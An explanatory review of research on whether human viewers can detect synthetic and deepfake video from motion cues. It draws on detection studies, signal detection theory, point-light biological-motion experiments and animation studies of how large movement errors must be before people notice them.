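# Can people spot synthetic video from motion, and for how long?

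## What counts as a motion cue, and how detection is measured

Synthetic video is video that a generative model makes wholly or in part. The best-known term is deepfake, which usually means a clip in which software has swapped a person's face or changed their words. Newer generators, such as Google's Veo and Alibaba's Wan, can make an entire scene from a written description or a single picture. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, calls this a step from "evidence tampering" to "event fabrication", because a forger no longer needs footage of a real event.

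Programs called detectors classify videos as real or synthetic, but most people who see a doubtful clip have only their own eyes to judge it. Human vision recognises a walking person from very little information, so viewers might be able to spot synthetic video by its movement even when every frame looks right. How well they can do this depends partly on where the movement came from, because some synthetic video contains real movement.

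### Where the movement comes from

In a face swap, software replaces one person's face in real footage and largely keeps the original movement. Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* that a "source" video supplies the identity and a "destination" video supplies the movement and its timing. If the person in the destination video blinks on the fifth frame, so does the person in the finished fake. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, add that a swap also keeps head pose and background. The gait and gestures in a face swap are therefore real. Errors over time can still arise where the new face joins the original head. Becker and colleagues note that the new inner face may shift slightly during the clip, while the ears still belong to the original person and move accordingly.

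A lip-sync model redraws the mouth to fit a soundtrack, which may be a cloned voice, and leaves the eyes, head and hands as the camera recorded them. Facial reenactment keeps a person's identity but takes the expressions and head movements from another source. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) introduces a collection of about 380,000 fakes in five languages. Some of the systems used to make them start from a still portrait. Two of these copy real movement from a video of another person, and two have only an audio track, so they have to generate every nod and blink.

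Yang and colleagues used the pulse, which shows in video as faint changes of skin colour, to measure how much of a recording's original timing survives manipulation. They compared heart rates estimated from video with readings from pulse sensors worn by the people recorded. The estimates were off by an average of 3.1 beats per minute for untouched recordings, 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfer (reenactment from another person's video). This suggests that a face swap keeps part of the original rhythm and that motion transfer loses most of it, but it has no direct bearing on human detection because viewers do not consciously see a pulse in a face.

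Fully generated video normally isn't made from an existing video. A text-to-video model works from a written prompt, and an image-to-video model works from a picture that becomes the first frame. *Wan-Animate* (2025), a technical report from Alibaba, explains that the company's Wan model receives the picture along with a mask that marks the first frame to keep and the rest to generate. The picture determines how everything looks at the start, but not how it moves. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used both methods to imitate the same 271 real clips of people speaking in public. They gave open-source generators either the first frame of a real clip or a description that another model had written from four of its frames.

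Wan-Animate is an exception. It extracts a moving stick figure and images of the face from a reference video, then makes a new character repeat the body movements and expressions. The result can be an invented person in an invented scene with a real person's walk. So a video labeled "AI-generated" may contain no invented movement to detect.

### Four kinds of evidence in one clip

A motion cue is evidence of fakery that exists only across frames. For example, a fully generated clip might show a town's mayor wading up a flooded street and announcing that the dam has burst. Her boots slide forward at moments when they should be planted, which is a motion cue because no single frame looks wrong. Her hand on the railing has six fingers, but that is an appearance cue, since one frame is enough to show it. The clip also has an audio cue, because her voice sounds as if it was recorded in a studio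 although she is standing in the rain. A viewer who lives in the town would also know that the river has no dam. That is a context cue, and it would be just as suspicious in a transcript.

Pausing the video settles most cases, but not all. If a coat has five buttons at the start of a clip and four at the end, nothing has moved wrongly, but the fault shows only when frames are compared, so it counts as a motion cue under the across-frames definition. *Limits of Visual Saliency Models for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing distorted geometry as spatial, and implausible motion and drifting identity as temporal. Other papers divide faults differently. *Skyra* (2025), which describes a detector that points to visible flaws, lists "Motion Forgery" beside colour and texture faults, and puts "Unnatural Movement" under violations of physical and logical laws. In *MotionInsight*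 (2026), trained annotators scored a moving object for consistency, continuity and physical plausibility. Percentages for "motion" from two studies may therefore not cover the same faults.

Speech that does not match the lips is awkward in another way, because viewers need both sound and picture to notice it. Muting the clip removes the cue without changing how the mouth moves. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) sorts viewers' cues into visual, audio and knowledge groups, with lip mismatch in the visual group and synchronisation in the audio group. The visual group also includes both irregular blinking, a motion cue, and unnatural lighting, an appearance cue. The 195 participants ticked the cues they had used for each clip, and in about 80% of deepfake trials they ticked cues from all three groups. Researchers cannot tell whether movement led to a correct answer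 in those trials.

Experimenters can narrow down which cues viewers use by removing others. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of overconfidence and sharing, removed the sound from every clip, partly because many of the generated ones had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. Shykula and colleagues also muted their clips, and excluded candidates with on-screen text. Scores from muted clips don't show how well people detect fakes with the sound on, and sound can make fakes easier or harder to spot. Segna and colleagues found that viewers took fakes from one lip-sync system, KeySync, for real 38% of the time when the voice was cloned and 63% of the time when it was the speaker's own recording. The higher figure comes from only 30 clips, and the cloned voice may also have made the generated mouths look worse, so what people heard probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

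### How researchers put the question

In the most common test, viewers watch a single clip and choose whether it is real or fake. Shykula and colleagues had volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judge 30 silent five-second clips each. The volunteers could replay a clip up to ten times and were not told that half of the clips were fake. Some studies use a graded scale instead. Segna and colleagues offered four steps from "real" to "fake" and counted the two closest to "real" as "real".

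A second format presents one real and one synthetic clip, side by side or in succession, and asks the viewer to identify which is which. In *Real or Synthetic?*, Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) showed 36 observers the clips in succession and varied which cues were available. Accuracy was highest when observers could use the picture and lowest when they had only the sound. Being suspicious of every clip doesn't help viewers in this format, because they can't call both clips fake. But in everyday life, people seldom have a real counterpart for comparison.

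Both formats tell people to look for fakes, which changes how they watch. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, recorded the eye movements of 40 people and concluded that merely knowing a video might be generated can turn passive watching into a search for anomalies. Unprompted tests try to avoid this. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, told 2,016 people that they would be rating communication styles, showed them two ten-second clips, and only afterwards explained deepfakes and asked whether the clips had been real. Participants therefore answered from memory after attending to something else, as the design intended.

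Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, asked viewers a vaguer question, whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. One group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four of them plus a deepfake. 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes. The deepfake did not make people more likely to report something odd, though it was one especially polished fake by a visual-effects artist.

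People sometimes see more than they report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues flashed an unexpected red line while people were busy with another task. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% still picked the correct side when they had to choose between left and right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People asked an open question tend to leave out what they are unsure of. Some of Lewis and colleagues' viewers may likewise have sensed something odd about the fake Cruise and not thought it worth mentioning.

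Scores from different test formats can't be compared directly. Lewis and colleagues warned a third group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and 21.6% selected only the fake. That result is consistent with choosing one clip at random, which succeeds 20% of the time, but also with judging each clip separately at 74% accuracy, which gets all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵).

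### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Two rates summarize most of the results of a single-clip test. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic videos that viewers call synthetic. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of real videos that they call synthetic. Accuracy is H on synthetic videos and 1 − F on real ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two accuracies, and guessing gives 50% on average.

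Signal detection theory, the standard framework in the study of perception, separates how well people can tell the clips apart from how ready they are to say "synthetic". In the simplest version, each clip leaves the viewer with some amount of evidence that it is fake. Real clips produce a bell curve of such evidence, and synthetic clips produce a second curve of the same width, further along. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "synthetic" above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

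d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Response bias measures where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the viewer is reluctant to answer "synthetic", and a negative c means that the viewer is quick to.

Two hypothetical groups each watch 100 synthetic clips and 100 real ones. Both correctly identify 70 of the synthetic clips, but group A also mistakes 20 of the real clips for synthetic and group B mistakes 60. The z values are 0.524 for the shared hit rate of 0.70, −0.842 for group A's false-alarm rate of 0.20 and 0.253 for group B's false-alarm rate of 0.60.

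| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 55% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 0.27 |
| Bias, c | +0.16 | −0.39 |

Both groups spot 70% of the fakes, but Group B can barely tell real clips from synthetic ones and mostly answers "synthetic".

The same arithmetic changes how a low score reads. Shykula and colleagues point out that a fake with no visible fault at all should not score 0%, because viewers will still call it fake as often as they call genuine footage fake. In their test that rate was 24.0%, and clips from their most convincing generator, an image-to-video version of Lightricks' LTX 2.3, scored 25.2%. It follows that 50% is the wrong yardstick for accuracy on fakes alone. The paper describes its overall 52.6% as near chance, yet with 24.0% false alarms it works out at a d′ of about 0.77 and a c of about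 +0.32: weak but real sensitivity, from viewers who leaned towards "real". (That treats all the volunteers as one viewer, a shortcut that Nartker and colleagues also use.)

Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret than d′, but it depends on the viewer's threshold for calling a clip synthetic. A viewer with 75% hits and 25% false alarms and a viewer with 99% hits and 49% false alarms both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but their d′ values are 1.35 and 2.35. Accuracy also depends on the test format. An unbiased viewer with a d′ of 1 should get about 69% right when judging single clips and about 76% right when picking the synthetic clip from a pair, because each decision then uses evidence from two clips.

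### What "reliably" would have to mean

There is no agreed pass mark for d′. Someone who correctly judged 90% of real clips and 90% of fake ones would have a d′ of 2.56. Accuracy on real clips matters because most video people see is genuine, and frequent false alarms would make them doubt much of it. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers labelled real clips as generated in 22.8% of their judgements.

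The accuracy would also have to hold for different viewers. Volunteers from technical universities are a narrow sample, and so are Chen and Goh's participants, who were all aged 21 to 40. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compared hearing people with deaf and hard-of-hearing people and found that their accuracy differed by 11.6 percentage points. The groups also differed in bias. Exactly half of the clips were fake, but deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers answered "fake" in 56.1% of trials and hearing viewers in 49.1%.

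Differences between generators are larger still. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, cite earlier studies of deepfake video in which human accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. Viewers caught between 25.2% and 76.5% of the fully generated clips that Shykula and colleagues made for their own collection, depending on the generator, so an average over generators may not describe any of them. The type of generation is also a poor predictor of detection. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found image-to-video clips much easier to recognise than text-to-video ones (79% against 43%), but image-to-video was harder for two of the three generators that Shykula and colleagues tested both ways.

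In ordinary viewing, people watch a video once, usually with no warning that it might be synthetic, and often on a feed where a friend's comment or a familiar account has already suggested what to believe. The crisis-video study acknowledges as a limitation that its controlled interface leaves out this social setting. Most of the tests above also give viewers a reason to be suspicious, which probably makes them better at detection than they would otherwise be.

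Even high overall accuracy does not show that people spot synthetic video from motion. Viewers would still have to succeed when movement is the only cue, or do clearly worse when an experimenter removes it. Perception researchers can test the first with a point-light display, a film that shows only moving dots at a person's joints or facial landmarks.

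## Perception experiments on human movement

The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson introduced point-light displays in 1973. According to a Hanover College student exercise, he put patches of reflective tape on a person and recorded the person walking, running and dancing in total darkness, so that only the patches were visible. Viewers saw no figure in still photographs of the patches, but once the patches moved, they saw a human being and could tell walking from running. Ten to twelve spots at the main joints were enough. If the walker stood still, viewers saw only a jumble of lights.

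Johansson then measured how long this takes. In *Spatio-temporal differentiation and integration in visual motion perception* (1976), he showed viewers ten moving spots for 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. All of them saw a person in motion at 0.2 seconds, and 40% did at 0.1 seconds. Near the threshold, the spots moved about 10 minutes of arc, or less than 2 mm on a screen 60 cm away.

*Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies* tested Mundurucu people, an Indigenous group in the Brazilian Amazon, who had never seen animations of dot figures. They were close to perfect at judging which way an upright figure was walking, so long practice with films and screens does not explain the skill.

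### What else the dots reveal

In *Recognizing friends by their walk* (1977), Cutting and Kozlowski found that people could identify themselves and others from lights on the joints, with little practice and no feedback. Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978) summarise ten further experiments in which viewers could also tell whether a stranger was a man or a woman. Judging this takes longer than recognising that the lights show a person. According to *Temporal and spatial factors in gait perception that influence gender recognition*, viewers need more than 1.6 seconds of film, and 2.7 seconds is fully adequate, so the threshold is roughly two step cycles. The film also has to run at close to normal speed.

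Point-light films also carry information about effort. Viewers can judge the weight a person is lifting to within 3–4 kg, according to Lancaster University's *Point-light display*. In 1983, Runeson and Frykholm filmed people pretending that a box was heavier or lighter than it was, and viewers could tell that they were pretending. Detecting this pretence is a different task from detecting synthetic video. A pretending lifter still has a real body and a real box, and the weight of the box shapes the movement whatever the lifter intends. A generated lifter has no real box, so the movement can't reveal its true weight.

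People can also pick out a walker hidden among distracting dots, even when each distractor copies the path of one of the walker's joints in the wrong place. Their sensitivity rises far more steeply with the number of visible joints than with the number of dots drifting in one direction. They also combine information about a walker for up to 3 seconds, eight times longer than for simple drift. Shykula and colleagues' five-second clips therefore gave viewers plenty of time to take in a gait, but a one-second shot in a news montage may show little more than that someone is walking.

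### Posture or the path of the feet

Viewers are much less likely to recognise a walker shown as moving dots when the film is upside down. This inversion effect also occurs with faces, where psychologists treat it as evidence of specialised processing, according to Foglia, Siddiqui and colleagues (2021) in *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Turning the film over keeps the distances and timings among the dots the same but changes how they move relative to gravity, which seems to be part of the explanation. Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, cite evidence that the effect shrinks when the actual gravity around the observer changes.

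Researchers disagree about what viewers extract from the dots. Some think the visual system reads a body posture from each frame and links the postures together. Beintema and Lappe (2002) supported this view by showing that people still saw a walker when the dots moved to new places on the body every few frames, so that no dot followed the path of a joint. Others think viewers rely heavily on the paths of individual dots, especially those on the feet. Troje and Westhoff (2006) destroyed the shape of a walker's body by shifting each dot to a random position and letting it move as before. Viewers could still tell which way the figure was heading. They did worse when the scrambled film was upside down, and the feet alone accounted for this drop.

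Lange and Lappe (2008), in *The role of spatial and temporal information in biological motion perception*, separated the two kinds of information. They made an eleven-dot walker on an invisible treadmill and scrambled the positions of the dots, the order of the frames, both or neither. Eight observers then did two tasks:

- They judged whether the walker faced left or right. With the body shape intact they were right 98.4% of the time, and with scrambled positions 50.8%, which is guessing. Shuffling the frames made no significant difference.
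- They judged whether it was walking forward or backward. They were right 99% of the time when shape and frame order were both intact, and at chance otherwise.

Viewers can tell which way someone faces from postures alone, but they need the postures in the right order to see how the person is moving. Lange and Lappe's 50.8% conflicts with Troje and Westhoff's result. The most likely reason is that Lange and Lappe used a walker generated by a formula, and its feet may lack the accelerations of a recorded gait.

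Other experiments suggest that people can use both form and motion, and that form is the stronger cue. Lee and Chang (2019), in *Biological motion perception is differentially predicted by Autistic trait domains*, asked forty people which way walkers made of moving dots faced. One walker kept its body layout while every dot moved at constant speed, and another kept natural dot movements in shuffled positions. People needed 151 milliseconds for the first and 274 for the second. *Effects of aging on biological motion discrimination* (2010) likewise reports that younger and older people both rely more on global form than on local motion.

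Recognising a person from form can take more than a single pose. In *Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations*, 100 people watched a walking figure, made of dots, whose size changed at random from frame to frame. They had been told nothing about human figures, and 60% of them described a person. In another group, who saw the dots hold one characteristic posture, 27% did.

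This dispute matters for synthetic video because a generator could produce believable postures in a believable order and still get the fine timing of the feet wrong. If viewers rely mostly on form, many would accept such a walk as real. None of these experiments tested that directly.

### Why constant speed looks uneven

People slow down when they draw a tight curve. Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, trace the observation to Binet and Courtier, who worked in the 1890s, and the formula to Lacquaniti and colleagues in 1983:

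v = K·κ^(−1/3)

Here v is the speed along the path, κ is the curvature at that point (one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle), and K is a constant for the movement. If the curvature increases eightfold, the speed halves. The name "two-thirds power law" comes from the equivalent equation for angular speed, v·κ = K·κ^(2/3).

The curvature at the pointed ends of an ellipse is greater than the curvature on its flat sides by the cube of the ratio of its length to its width. Under the law, speed is inversely proportional to the cube root of curvature, so a hand that obeys it while tracing an ellipse four times as long as it is wide moves four times as fast along the sides as round the ends.

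In Viviani and Stucchi's *Biological Movements Look Uniform* (1992), viewers watched a moving point and judged whether its speed was steady. It looked steady if and only if it followed the two-thirds power law, which relates the speed of human movement to the curvature of its path, even though its speed varied by more than 200%. A point moving at constant speed looked strongly uneven, and the illusion persisted even after viewers were shown true constant speed.

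Dayan, Inzelberg and Flash (2012), in *Altered Perceptual Sensitivity to Kinematic Invariants in Parkinson's Disease*, let viewers set the speed themselves. A white spot circled an invisible ellipse, and viewers pressed arrow keys until its movement looked as uniform as possible. Each key press changed the strength of the link between speed and curvature. A value of 0 gave constant speed, and 0.333 gave the power law. Ten healthy people with an average age of 60 chose these values on average:

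| Time for one lap | Ellipse 4 times as long as wide | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 0.339 | 0.299 | 0.108 |
| 3.85 seconds | 0.249 | 0.177 | 0.087 |
| 6.8 seconds | 0.225 | 0.122 | 0.016 |

The viewers matched the law almost exactly for fast movement on a long, thin ellipse but hardly at all for slow movement on a nearly round one. According to the same study, the movements people produce deviate from the law's exponent of one-third in a similar way.

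Some of this sensitivity may be present at birth. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions...*, showed newborns two screens, one with a dot that obeyed the law and one with a dot that broke it. The 51 babies in the final sample looked at the rule-breaking dot for 26.1 seconds on average and at the other for 20.5. The effect was small, explaining 4% of the variance, and faded in the second half of the test. Méary and colleagues also say the babies may have looked longer at the rule-breaking dot because it was harder to follow, rather than because it surprised them.

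Viviani and Stucchi took their illusion as evidence that people interpret what they see partly through their own way of moving. Méary and colleagues prefer an explanation within the visual system, because newborns have little movement of their own to draw on. The law itself is not firmly established. Fraser and colleagues list exponents that depart from one-third, such as about one-quarter for crawling fly larvae, and report that the usual method of calculation can find the law in purely random paths. A program that tested suspicious videos for an exponent of exactly one-third would therefore be unreliable. The perceptual result is better supported, and it means that a viewer who calls a movement "uneven" or "robotic" may be reacting to a hand whose speed is perfectly steady.

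### Smooth movement and the minimum-jerk rule

The second regularity concerns smoothness. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which is what throws passengers about when a driver stamps on the brake and lets go. The minimum-jerk model holds that, among all the ways of making a movement in a time T, people choose one that keeps total squared jerk as low as possible:

J = ∫₀ᵀ |d³r/dt³|² dt

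Here r is the position of the hand. For a straight reach over a distance D that starts and ends at rest, the solution is

x(t) = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/T.

The hand speeds up gently, peaks halfway at 1.875 times its average speed and slows down just as gently, so its speed plotted against time forms a bell curve. According to Fraser and colleagues, Huh and Sejnowski derived the power-law exponent from the same minimum-jerk model. They obtained 0.330 for an ellipse, higher values for spirals and lower values for rounded polygons, and confirmed the pattern in measurements of real movement.

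In *Reduced sensitivity to minimum-jerk biological motion in autism spectrum conditions*, Cook, Saygin and colleagues (2009) tested whether viewers notice when a movement departs from minimum jerk. Participants watched two short animations of a hand moving up and down and picked the one that looked less natural. One was always a blend of 85% minimum-jerk movement and 15% constant speed. The other was almost entirely constant speed in the first trials, and the program made it more natural after three correct answers in a row and less natural after an error. This procedure converges on the difference that a person identifies correctly 79.4% of the time, a d′ of about 1.16. A second condition showed a falling tennis ball instead of a hand, with gravitational motion in place of minimum jerk.

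The sixteen non-autistic adults could spot the altered hand once its motion contained about 29% constant speed, but needed 48% for the ball. They were more sensitive to unnatural timing in a body than in an object, although the ball moved faster and crossed the screen only once, which may have made it harder to judge.

### Experiments that ask whether a movement looks natural

Lee and Chang ran a similar test on whole point-light walkers. Viewers chose the more natural of two walkers, one that moved at constant speed and one that kept part of its natural speeding up and slowing down. On average, the second walker needed 49% of its natural acceleration before people could tell the two apart, and a new group of 21 people gave the same figure. This is not directly comparable with Cook and colleagues' 29%, because their test measured when people first notice a departure from nearly natural movement,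 while Lee and Chang's measured when people first notice naturalness in artificial movement.

Yokosaka and colleagues stretched or shrank the height and duration of a recorded point-light jump in 81 combinations and had 32 people rate the results online. The time a jumper spends in the air grows with the square root of the height, so a jump twice as high should last about 1.4 times as long. Ratings were highest for jumps that roughly followed this rule, even when height and duration were both far from those of the recorded jump. The lowest-rated jumps included those twice as high in half the time, which implies roughly eight times normal gravity. Jumps half as high that lasted twice as long (about an eighth of normal gravity) looked less odd. Viewers checked whether the flight was consistent with gravity rather than whether this particular person had jumped that way. A generated jump consistent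 with gravity would presumably pass the same check.

Only one of these experiments, Kobayashi and Motoyoshi's *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* (2019), used ordinary film. Ten observers watched 22 clips, including walking people, juggling, fountains and fire, and found the fastest and slowest playback speeds that still looked natural. For most scenes, they accepted anything from half to twice the original speed. The range was significantly narrower for nine clips that showed human movement or falling objects. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that viewers can explain away a wrong speed in the other scenes, because a slowed fountain might be a thicker liquid and fast-swaying trees might be in a stronger wind. In the flood clip from the previous section, the mayor's stride would therefore be a better place to look for bad timing than the water around her legs.

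### How much viewers differ

Individual viewers vary widely around the averages in this field. The standard errors that Lee and Chang report imply that viewers' naturalness thresholds had a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points around the mean of 49%. Seven of the 23 non-autistic people Cook and colleagues tested did not produce a usable threshold.

Some of the variation follows known differences between groups, but inconsistently. The autistic adults in Cook and colleagues' experiment had thresholds of about 40% for both the hand and the ball, so they lacked the extra sensitivity to bodies that the non-autistic group showed. Lee and Chang measured autistic traits in the general population and found nearly the opposite. People with more autistic-like scores for switching attention were better at the naturalness task, and this result held in the second group. Total trait scores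 did not predict performance. Foglia and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found only a weak correlation (0.14) between IQ and point-light performance in non-autistic people. Age matters more, at least for some displays. Older people were less accurate than younger ones when a walker display contained both form and local motion.

In Dayan and colleagues' study, twelve people with Parkinson's disease were less subject to the illusion than the healthy group, in that they chose speeds closer to truly constant ones. The disease also changes how people move, and the same paper describes drawing movements that lack normal smoothness or run at nearly constant speed. Genuine footage of a person with Parkinson's could therefore break the regularities that viewers expect, and anyone who judged authenticity by natural-looking movement would call it fake.

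### From recognising a walk to catching a forgery

Most of these experiments asked people what they saw, and none asked whether the film was genuine. Observers who could tell which way Lange and Lappe's shuffled walker faced almost certainly noticed its body jumping between poses, but the task gave them no way to report it. They read the unshuffled walker almost perfectly even though it came from a formula, not a recording of a person, so recognising a walk is little evidence that it is real.

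Researchers also altered the movements in very simple ways, by scrambling dots, reversing frames, removing acceleration from an entire film or changing the strength of gravity. A video generator trained on real footage can make more local errors, such as a foot that slides for a few frames in an otherwise normal stride. Studies of animated characters and of point-light faces from deepfakes come closer to testing errors of that size. Viewers in the naturalness tests also knew that they should judge the movement, and they could compare two films, adjust one repeatedly or watch it on a loop.

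A face swap poses a different problem, because its body movement is real and obeys every regularity described above. The movement's only flaw is that it belongs to someone else. People who know the supposed subject could in principle notice this, given Cutting and Kozlowski's findings about friends. Pilz and Thornton (2016), in *Idiosyncratic body motion influences person recognition*, tested what happens when face and movement do not match. Participants learned to recognise two computer-animated men who had the same body but different faces, and who performed a karate routine slightly differently. The experimenters then blended the faces in steps of 10% and gave each blend the movements of one man or the other.

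When the face was clearly one man's, the 13 participants in the analysis mostly went by the face, whoever's movements it had. The movements determined their answers only when the face was ambiguous, shifting the point at which people were equally likely to name either man by about 10 percentage points of blending. A good face swap shows a clear face, so a viewer who knows the person and senses that the walk is wrong would probably still trust the face, unless the person is far away or the picture is poor.

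## How large a movement error must be before people notice

Recording an actor for every throw in a football game is expensive, so animators speed up, stretch or bend a few recordings to cover many cases. Every edit makes the movement slightly wrong, and game and film studios want those errors to go unseen. Researchers in computer graphics have measured how wrong a movement can get before viewers object. Many of their experiments start from a correct movement and add one error of known size, unlike the experiments with scrambled dots.

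Many studies use a staircase procedure. The viewer calls each animation correct or incorrect, and the program enlarges the error after "correct" and shrinks it after "incorrect". The size of the error settles around the acceptance threshold, which is the error that the viewer accepts half the time. This threshold depends on how readily the viewer calls a movement correct (response bias) as well as how well they can detect the error (sensitivity).

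### Limbs that change length

Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne (2004), in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, showed ten observers a two-segment line figure, described as an arm on a table seen from above. The hand moved in a small circle, and observers picked which of two showings contained a change in the arm's length. The change came at the same posture throughout a block of trials, and they learned after each answer whether they were right. Under these conditions they could detect a change of 2.7%, about the smallest difference people can see between two still lines.

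Seven new observers, who could not predict the change and saw the hand go round once instead of twice, needed a change of 5.6% to notice it. The threshold rose to 10.5% when observers also had to count how often the hand reversed direction, even though they were looking straight at the arm.

Observers were also better at noticing the arm growing than shrinking. When the change took four seconds and observers were counting reversals, they noticed growth at 6.9% and shrinkage only at 19.7%. Harrison and colleagues repeated the comparison with 34 more people and got much the same result. They suggest that only lengthening attracts attention. However, observers had to say whether the arm had grown or shrunk, so a habit of answering "longer" when unsure could account for part of the gap. Moving the counting task to a faint dot well below the arm raised the thresholds to 17.6% for growth and 23.3%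 for shrinkage.

If these figures carry over to video, a viewer reading the caption on the flood clip could miss the mayor's forearm shortening by nearly a fifth over four seconds. A coat sleeve might hide an even larger change, because the forearm's ends are harder to see.

### Falls, collisions and throws

Students asked to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube often draw a curve, although the ball goes straight. They do much better when they see the event simulated, according to Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues (2014) in *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*. Proffitt and Gilden found that people watching an object move judge it reasonably well when they can treat it as a single moving point, but less well when they must also take its spin into account (cited by O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003, in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of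 physically based animations*).

Viewers also notice some errors in human jumps more easily than others. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded jumps and found that viewers noticed wrong horizontal speed more easily than wrong vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Viewers tolerate errors in spin more. Majkowska and Faloutsos (2007), in *Flipping with Physics*, used a computer to turn single flips into multiple flips, and viewers did not see the resulting small errors in rotation and take-off angle.

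O'Sullivan and colleagues animated one ball hitting another. On average, viewers accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between the contact and the second ball's departure, about a frame and a half of film at 24 frames a second. Viewers preferred balls that left too fast to balls that left too slowly, and paths that spread too wide to paths that were too narrow. Kaiser and Proffitt had run similar tests in 1987 and found that viewers were more tolerant when the struck ball veered downward, which they explained by viewers expecting gravity. But their moving ball always hit from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues also had it hit from below, viewers became more tolerant of upward errors instead, so gravity was not the reason.

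Their viewers were also nearly twice as tolerant of wrong angles as Kaiser and Proffitt's, possibly because the newer display showed large shaded spheres instead of small flat disks. This suggests that the threshold depends heavily on the display. When the second ball started moving before the first had touched it, viewers also accepted a far larger gap between the balls if the camera angle hid it.

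Vicovaro and colleagues recorded a man throwing a tennis ball, transferred his movements to a realistic character and changed the speed at which the ball left the hand. Fifteen volunteers, who could hold a real tennis ball while they judged, said whether the ball's flight matched the throw. In a later experiment, a ramp launched the ball at the same speed and angle as the man had. The table lists the average change in speed that viewers accepted half the time.

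| | Ball too slow | Ball too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Man, overarm | 25.8% | 47.9% |
| Man, underarm | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| Ramp, overarm path | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ramp, underarm path | 38.8% | 14.2% |

A ball thrown underarm 48% too fast lands more than twice as far away as it should, and viewers accept the throw as correct half the time. Response bias alone can't explain the table, because a general reluctance to say "incorrect" would raise the thresholds for slow and fast balls alike. Perhaps viewers assume that a person gave the ball an extra push they didn't see, which a ramp can't do.

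Making the thrower's arm speed up or slow down to match the ball did not significantly help. In older work with cruder figures, viewers were fairly insensitive even to a ball that kept accelerating after it left the hand, which is physically impossible. Vicovaro and colleagues suspect that people would be stricter about a heavy object, so a tennis ball is probably a lenient test.

### Contact and effort

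Timing errors also matter when one person touches another. For *Push it real*, Hoyet, McDonnell and O'Sullivan (2012) recorded one person pushing another, then changed the timing of the second person's reaction. Viewers accepted errors of more than 150 milliseconds (between three and four frames at 24 frames a second) less than half the time, whether the reaction came early or late. They also noticed when the reaction did not match the force of the push, though they were more forgiving of a stagger that was too big than of one that was too small. Smaller timing errors are noticeable in some finger movements. Jörg, Hodgins and O'Sullivan (2010) found that viewers could detect hand animation that was out of sync by as little as 0.1 seconds.

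Viewers can also misread an error instead of noticing it. Jörg and colleagues report that wrong finger movements sometimes changed what people thought was happening in a scene without lowering their opinion of the animation. In *Perceptual Effects of Inconsistency in Human Animations* (2019), Kenny, Mahmood and colleagues put people's movements on bodies of a different build, and propose that viewers explain the mismatch as a change in the object being handled. For instance, a heavy body with a light man's lifting movement seems to be lifting something heavier. The objects in that line of work were invisible, so viewers could imagine whatever weight made sense.

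Yamac, O'Sullivan and Neff (2024) addressed this gap in *Understanding the Impact of Visual and Kinematic Information on the Perception of Physicality Errors* by showing the dumbbell. Viewers in virtual reality watched characters whose movements came from real lifters, sometimes with a dumbbell heavier or lighter than the one the lifter had held. They judged effort mostly from the movement and weight mostly from the size of the dumbbell. Large mismatches looked less natural, but mismatches among easy lifts often went unnoticed. Bulging muscles and a strained face made the wrong movement harder to spot if the strain suited the dumbbell on screen. Appearance can therefore hide errors in movement, so motion cues may become less reliable as pictures improve.

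### Realistic bodies and faces

Viewers are more sensitive to movement errors in figures that look human. In an early comparison by Hodgins and colleagues, described by McDonnell (2012) in *Appealing Virtual Humans*, people were better at noticing changes in movement on a solid computer-modelled body than on a stick figure. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, added the same errors to the airborne part of jumps by three types of character, and viewers were more sensitive to some of the errors on the more human-like ones. Seeing the character prepare for the jump may also have helped, but the researchers found no sign that viewers were noticing a mismatch between the preparation and the flight.

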